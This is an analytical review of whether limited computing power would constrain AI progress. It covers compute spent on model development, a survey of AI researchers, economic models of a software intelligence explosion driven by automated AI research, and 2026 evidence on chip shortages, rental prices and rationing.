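In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report direct measurements of the chip-hours used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. Development, which includes failed runs, ablations and searches for good settings, took 82.2% of the total, up from about 50% in earlier work on smaller models that needed little post-training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each of which has its own settings and data to work out. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training and more than 91% for every post-training stage. These shares exclude another 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate training data on a less powerful kind of chip.

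These records help to explain why the innovations in Barnett's catalogue seem to have needed so little compute. A developer that adopts a published technique still has to make it work with its own data, model size and other methods, and much of the development compute for Olmo 3 went into this work. A company would need such experiments even if every algorithm were public. The totals for the three companies also include spending on artificial data and models that they never released, so they don't measure the cost of discovering algorithms. They also don't show how much less spending would have been enough.

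Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch bases this on a projection that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Companies have since also begun using research compute to run AI systems that write code for their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not give the current share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on this use.

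### What researchers said they lacked

Company spending reflects what managers decided to buy, which may differ from what researchers felt was holding them back. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published the results in 2023 as *"The Main Resource is the Human"*. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, analysed the same survey.

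The researchers compiled a list of about 31,000 people. Most had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and some were technical staff in industry. The survey was completed by 410 people and partly answered by another 123, together less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities.

When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These answers show what projects needed rather than what was scarce, since a team can depend on skilled people and already have enough of them. Respondents were also asked what they would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled, which comes closer to measuring scarcity. About half (52%) would have hired researchers,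 programmers or engineers, about a fifth would have bought more or better compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data.

Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or available researchers. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. In answer to a separate question, 43% said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but this may partly reflect which projects they considered. One respondent wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". People who adapt to a shortage this way may stop noticing it.

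They answered differently about the field as a whole. Looking back on the previous decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress in AI, and 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms. A researcher can believe that compute drives the field and also that a colleague would help their own project more, without contradiction.

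University and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of chip-hours and were about equally worried about future access, although academics more often said that their needs had outgrown their supply. The amount of compute people already used predicted their worry better than where they worked, and heavy users in academia were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have chosen research areas that need more compute. If so, giving compute to everybody could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users would be the most eager to use it.

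The survey is weak evidence about frontier laboratories. Gelles and colleagues had to combine the top two usage categories because so few respondents had used more than 50,000 chip-hours on a project. Developing Olmo 3 took more than 160 times that amount. They accept that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models, but say that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. However, that minority builds the frontier models. The questionnaire and analysis code are public in CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, but research-ethics rules prevent CSET from releasing the raw answers, so outsiders cannot analyse the heaviest users separately.

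The preference for hiring may also have changed since 2022, because AI systems now do some of the work that respondents wanted more programmers to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the gain is real, a laboratory with a doubled budget might now buy compute to run coding systems instead of hiring.

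Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers in AI companies how much more progress they would make with only their researchers doubled, only their compute doubled, and both doubled. If doubling either one would help little but doubling both would help a great deal, researchers and compute cannot easily replace each other. Managers who compete for their company's chips might exaggerate what they could do with more of them. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would avoid that problem, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of some of the human staff.

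## Economic models of algorithms improving without more hardware

Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power will matter most if AI systems take over the research. A laboratory could then add researchers by running more copies of a program, while new chips might take years to arrive. If these AI researchers kept improving their own software, and each improvement came faster than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that early growth would depend on the supply of chips. Researchers have since used models from the economics of innovation to study whether software could keep improving without more chips.

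### The condition for an explosion

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case that algorithms could keep improving without more hardware. They illustrate it with a fixed set of chips that runs one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and later four. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before.

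| Papers needed for each doubling | Examples | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Triple each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Double each time | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Grow by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the bottom row, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. The times add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, after which efficiency would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop the improvement before then, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

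The general condition uses a quantity called the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, although slowing progress could still be fast for a while. For example, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises 32-fold in about 300 days.

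People already do this research, so r can be estimated before machines take it over. The estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They also quote more careful estimates by Epoch AI, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

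Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that these figures omit. Improvements after pre-training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not. These adjustments are all judgements, and together they are large enough to move r across the threshold.

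Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train no matter how quickly researchers think of improvements. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut each run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

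### More copies or better researchers

In this simple model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by this logic some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

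An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. The returns on efficiency and on capability must each be above 1, and the lower of the two determines how fast progress is.

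Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth. The most relevant is that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. The other three concern training. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86.

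The estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that research tasks vary in length in the same way as the 96 tasks METR uses for testing. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Horizons have recently doubled every 131 days. At that rate, five doublings would take less than two years and, in a bold prediction to base on 96 tasks, leave people with about 1% of their present research work.

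When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. More usefully, he found that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute for training and experiments, where most sceptics expect the bottleneck.

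### A ceiling on the speed of progress

The sceptics' argument rests on the compute that experiments need. Extra researchers can design better experiments, but beyond some point they will be waiting for chips. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines the usual one:

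Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the amount of compute, L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Its maximum is 1, at which they are interchangeable. If ρ is below 0, increasing one while the other stays fixed can raise Y only up to a limit.

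Set both weights to 0.5, hold compute at 1 and let ρ be −0.2. With L = 1, progress goes at its present speed, Y = 1. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, leaving

Y = 0.5^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Software cannot improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now, however much labour a laboratory adds. The same formula gives very different ceilings for other values of ρ.

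| ρ | Speed with 4 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

A ceiling on the speed of progress would still permit a burst of rapid improvement. At 32 times the present speed, improvements that now take a year would take 11 days. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, and once progress reached the ceiling, adding researchers could no longer make up for this, so progress would slow down again.

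Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100. Writers at Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, and concluded that an explosion would stop before software had become ten times as efficient. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

Davidson thinks these figures put the ceiling much too low. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, businesses adapt their ways of working to whatever they have in abundance, and ρ is closer to 0. Automated researchers who think quickly might adapt in days or weeks.

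The estimates also concern the number of workers rather than their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best, rather than all being of median ability. Their median answer was six times. Automated researchers might find improvements that need few large experiments, such as better ways of using a finished model. An explosion would need only one such way of making progress to remain available.

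Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't allow more of these, because the largest models also become more capable. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

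That reply counters the claim that experiments must keep pace with the largest models, but it does not show what would happen if experiments stopped growing altogether. In Barnett's catalogue of published innovations, the compute used for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, so there is no example from the past decade of fast progress on fixed hardware.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below about 30 hard to believe. He reached that view by considering what unlimited research labour could do and talking to AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Within his range, he expects bottlenecks to matter little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although the table already shows a threefold difference between −0.2 and 0 when labour has grown 1,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which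 he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour replace each other in AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If compute can readily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. Their basic equation is

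ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), is another way of expressing ρ. The inputs replace each other well enough to avoid a ceiling if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

They then allowed for the possibility that researchers must test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones. In that case, the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. When they added training compute to the equation, σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimate changed because the largest training runs grew faster than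 the price of each operation fell, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to a researcher.

If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next one so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

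The data are too weak to decide between them. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An incorrect ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. The assumption also gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. They also had to count all employees rather than just researchers, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites.

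Even the more encouraging answer is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, but σ in the basic equation fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. Neither figure is clearly different from 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, which is where the two equations differ.

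### How much each model must help with the next

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, avoids the question of what the production function looks like. Its central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, from more capable AI to more effective research, and from there back to better algorithms. Acceleration can sustain itself, with no growth in chips or staff, if

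(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* work on combining many tests into one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute, or each 2.7-fold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least

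1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. For Anthropic to meet the condition, switching to the newer model would have to make its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. There was no clear evidence at that time that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is

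4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

At 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback loop is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

They call the calculation very rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. These problems all suggest the true figure is below 9%.

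The 15% threshold is also uncertain and could be too high. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is the older estimate for pre-training. If software as a whole improves tenfold a year, as Ho of Epoch AI now guesses, the return to research rises to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then meet the condition. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and the compute that companies devote to automated coding has grown very quickly. Without figures from inside the companies, comparing 9% with 15% does not show whether they are above or below the threshold.

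Meeting the condition once would not guarantee an explosion either, because the effects can weaken as progress continues. If training involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run.

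AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work. Algorithms would then advance quickly while the economy changed little. Optimisation is especially suited to automation because a program can easily check whether a change has worked.

### Innovations that need larger training runs

All these estimates of r treat past software progress as the result of research effort. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the measured gain came from two innovations that became more valuable as developers used more training compute. If training runs stop growing, that source of progress stops too, even if researchers have all the compute they want for experiments.

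In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that existing models overstate what research effort alone can achieve. He also thinks they use too low a rate of software progress, which has the opposite effect. He expects correcting the rate to raise r several-fold, although replacing threefold with tenfold progress would only about double r if research effort grew as fast as before. On balance, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question. Innovations that gave large gains without more training compute would avoid the bottleneck, but he suspects they are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Better training data may be an exception, because nobody has shown that its benefits depend as much on scale.

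Using figures from the same experiments, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 at the growing scale of actual training runs. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only about 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

If research effort had been the same in both cases, the slower rate would roughly halve r, which happens to match the discount that Eth and Davidson applied for fixed hardware. But even the 155-fold gain came mostly from the single switch to the Transformer, so it is weak evidence of how steadily researchers find improvements at a fixed scale. The totals are also uncertain, since the experimenters have revised theirs.

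The Forethought notes suggest that scale dependence may be even more widespread. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts designs a constant twofold gain, but other researchers have estimated gains that grow with compute. One estimate is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and another is 20-fold at 10^20. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly on small models, which produce too few good answers to reward.

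Forethought still does not share Ho's conclusion that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely. Its notes compare innovations to a series of pools, each of which opens when training compute reaches a certain level. If so, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to how much remains to be found at larger ones. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might yield many algorithms that were useless at 10^27, even if no more chips arrived afterwards.

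Ho and Forethought therefore disagree less about the past than about what is left to discover at the scale where an explosion would begin. Ho takes the absence of large gains at a fixed scale as evidence that they are rare. Forethought argues that larger training runs open up new kinds of improvement, which would make this absence weak evidence about scales researchers have not yet reached. Forethought shows that large gains are possible but offers no evidence that they exist. Their probability estimates are still fairly close. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, which is inside the 10–40% range Davidson gives for a very similar event.

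### What developers report

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main signs of acceleration that developers have published in 2026, all of them self-reported. Besides the fourfold gain in productivity, Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared decisions made by people and by its models during AI research. Its 2025 models did better than people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for automated coding shows that the company values the help, but not how much faster its research has become.

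These figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of algorithmic progress. The amount of code can grow, for instance, without improving a model. The developers' own tests gave more mixed results. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they mostly failed at complex debugging. Anthropic has also sorted its research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each. According to Tadepalli, it published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot use the ratings to test a model like his.

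Developers could not tell how close the ceiling is from a fourfold gain in research labour, even if the estimate of that gain were fully accurate. In the production function above, four times the labour speeds up progress 1.6-fold if the ceiling is 2, 1.9-fold if it is 32 and 2-fold if there is none. These predictions differ clearly only once research labour has grown much further, so developers could see steady acceleration for some time before learning whether their chips will stop it.

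## Market evidence on whether computing power is scarce

Buyers were clearly short of AI chips in 2026. The chips became more expensive to rent, and companies rationed their use, even though a given level of AI capability had become several times cheaper since 2024. But nobody can yet observe whether a lack of chips would stop AI systems from improving their own software.

### Cheaper operations and cheaper capabilities

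One argument that computing power is becoming less of a constraint is that hardware is getting cheaper and more plentiful. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, which makes each operation about 23% cheaper. The supply of chips has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which compounds to more than a hundredfold over four years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026. That figure counts chips sold or delivered, some of which may not be running yet.

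The price of a fixed capability has fallen faster than the price of an operation, because developers also find ways to get the same answer with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For a given score, the price of completing a test of hard science questions fell 5.3-fold a year, and the price of completing a mathematics test fell 11.7-fold. Their estimate for a software-engineering test was 4.7-fold, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price might have risen.

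Some of the price decline came from competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by looking at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in price to better software.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller fall. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests, then measured how the posted price per token changed for models of equal capability. This price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when recently released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini first appeared in Zhu's price data. From January to July 2026 the price did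 not fall.

The two studies differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value, while Zhu covers all models on sale. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above each of two capability levels, the price fell by just 37% and 57% a year, so the choice of months and tests probably matters too.

Customers buy tokens to get tasks done, so a model whose tokens cost half as much as another's is still more expensive if it needs three times as many. Researchers disagree about whether the price of a completed task is also falling. Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens each model used, so their results support a fall for short, self-contained questions. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 if buyers always choose the cheapest combination of model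 and reasoning setting. Of Zhu's own three series of per-task prices, one fell and two rose, but none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Those results do not refute Emberson and Roodman. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs depend on.

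Meanwhile, the best performance available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are bigger and reason at greater length. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would on tasks the models complete half of the time. If that is right, buyers have good reason to want more of this work even as the cost per task rises.

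### What buyers paid in 2026

Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, has become more expensive to rent, even though older chips should get cheaper as better ones arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the H100's rental price in April 2026. By October, the price on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report that also uses SemiAnalysis data.

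Prices for newer chips rose more steeply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives price changes since January from the data company Ornn. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for late November.

| Nvidia chip | Change, January to October 2026 | Rent per hour, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | $2.95 |
| H200 | +160% | $6.88 |
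| B200 | +120% | $9.52 |
| B300 | No figure | $10.85 |

The direction of the market is much clearer than the exact hourly price. The November prices deserve caution because EconoTimes does not name the company that collected them. Measures of the same chip can also differ considerably. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 price from actual deals with a median of $3.53 in advertisements. Prices also swing widely over short periods. The investor Tunguz noted that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in the spring.

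The 10^25 FLOP training run that would cost $22 million at $2 an hour would cost about $33 million at $2.95. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, and the H200 mainly adds more and faster memory. If buyers really pay more than twice as much for the H200, memory may be scarcer than arithmetic capacity.

These prices do not fit the overhang of cheap hardware that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010.

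### Rationing between customers and between teams

Higher prices did not bring demand down to the available supply, so companies also rationed computing power. In late March, Anthropic limited how many tokens its customers could use on weekday mornings, California time. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, Anthropic's model, was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That is nearly 23 hours of outages, whereas the 99.99% that software companies typically promise would allow 13 minutes. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in March, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. In April, the Microsoft subsidiary GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting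 a bottleneck*.

Contracts also became stricter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. By October, cloud companies often wanted as much as 30% of a multiyear contract in advance. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes Indian startups that had the money but were still waiting three or four months for chips.

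Usage limits at Anthropic and OpenAI show a shortage of computing power at the prices the two companies chose to charge. Higher prices might have made the limits unnecessary, but each company risked losing customers to the other if it raised its prices further. Rental prices for computing power also rose, which is better evidence of scarcity.

Google's researchers also competed with one another for chips. According to the October report, Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, then cut one of his teams' computing power in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Unnamed sources said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory until August, was frustrated by how little computing power went to long-term research. Such disputes prove little on their own, because every company has to divide its resources. But they suggest that a shortage of computing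 power for inference can become a shortage for experiments, since the same chips can often do both.

Anthropic's deal with a competitor is harder to explain if computing power is not scarce. In May, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $45 billion over several years, although Musk had publicly criticised Anthropic.

### Why supply could not catch up quickly

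Cloud companies had money to spend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. Chip sales kept growing too. Nvidia's revenue rose from $96.2 billion in its second fiscal quarter to $107.6 billion in its third, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

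The companies that make the hardware expanded more slowly. The May analysis in Hindustan Times compared five hyperscalers with about 50 of the largest manufacturers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. Since 2024, the hyperscalers had tripled their planned capital spending to more than $750 billion. The manufacturers had raised theirs by only half, to less than a third of the hyperscalers' total.

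TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was already running its most advanced factories at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Memory supply was at least as tight. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of DRAM, the standard working memory, and also make the faster high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that both need the same silicon wafers, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* cites an estimate that contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

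Even ordinary processors ran short, because AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and need more of these processors to coordinate the work. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one ordinary processor for every AI chip, while chatbot systems need one for every 12.

Industry insiders disagreed about which shortage mattered most. An analyst at SemiAnalysis said there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. The head of Vultr, a cloud company, blamed long building times and said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. Both could be right about different places. Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Quick relief is unlikely, since a company that obtains more chips may still lack a building or the electricity to run them.

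Manufacturers also had good reason to be cautious. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, when memory prices collapsed. A new factory needs demand to last for years after the present boom, and before it opens, better software could reduce how much memory AI needs.

### How efficiency can raise demand for chips

If the stock of chips triples in a year and rental prices still rise, demand must be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's newsletter reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3-fold to 4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. OpenAI's business customers and developers used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

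Gains in efficiency may account for some of this growth. Epoch AI argued this in an essay in early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient model called R1 and many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. According to the essay, better algorithms raise the performance a developer can expect from a large training run, which makes the run a better investment. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it, especially where it can replace human labour. Some techniques, though, such as distillation, do little to improve the return on large training runs.

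The essay's supporting evidence is that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. The essay also warns against relying on the Jevons paradox, the idea that people use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. Most studies of present-day energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption.

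What matters is how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that a task takes one chip-hour, a chip-hour costs $1, and customers buy 100 tasks a day. If the elasticity is constant, then

tasks wanted = 100 × (price per task)^(−elasticity)

If better software halves the chip time each task needs, a task costs 50 cents at the old rent. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much computing customers then want, and what happens to prices if only 100 chip-hours a day are available.

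| Elasticity | Tasks wanted at 50 cents | Chip-hours needed | Rent that balances supply and demand | New price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | $1.26 | $0.63 |

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers need fewer chips than before and chip rents halve. If it is 1.5, customers want 41% more chip-hours than exist, so rents rise by 26%, though each task still costs 37% less. The cost of using AI can therefore fall even when chips become scarcer.

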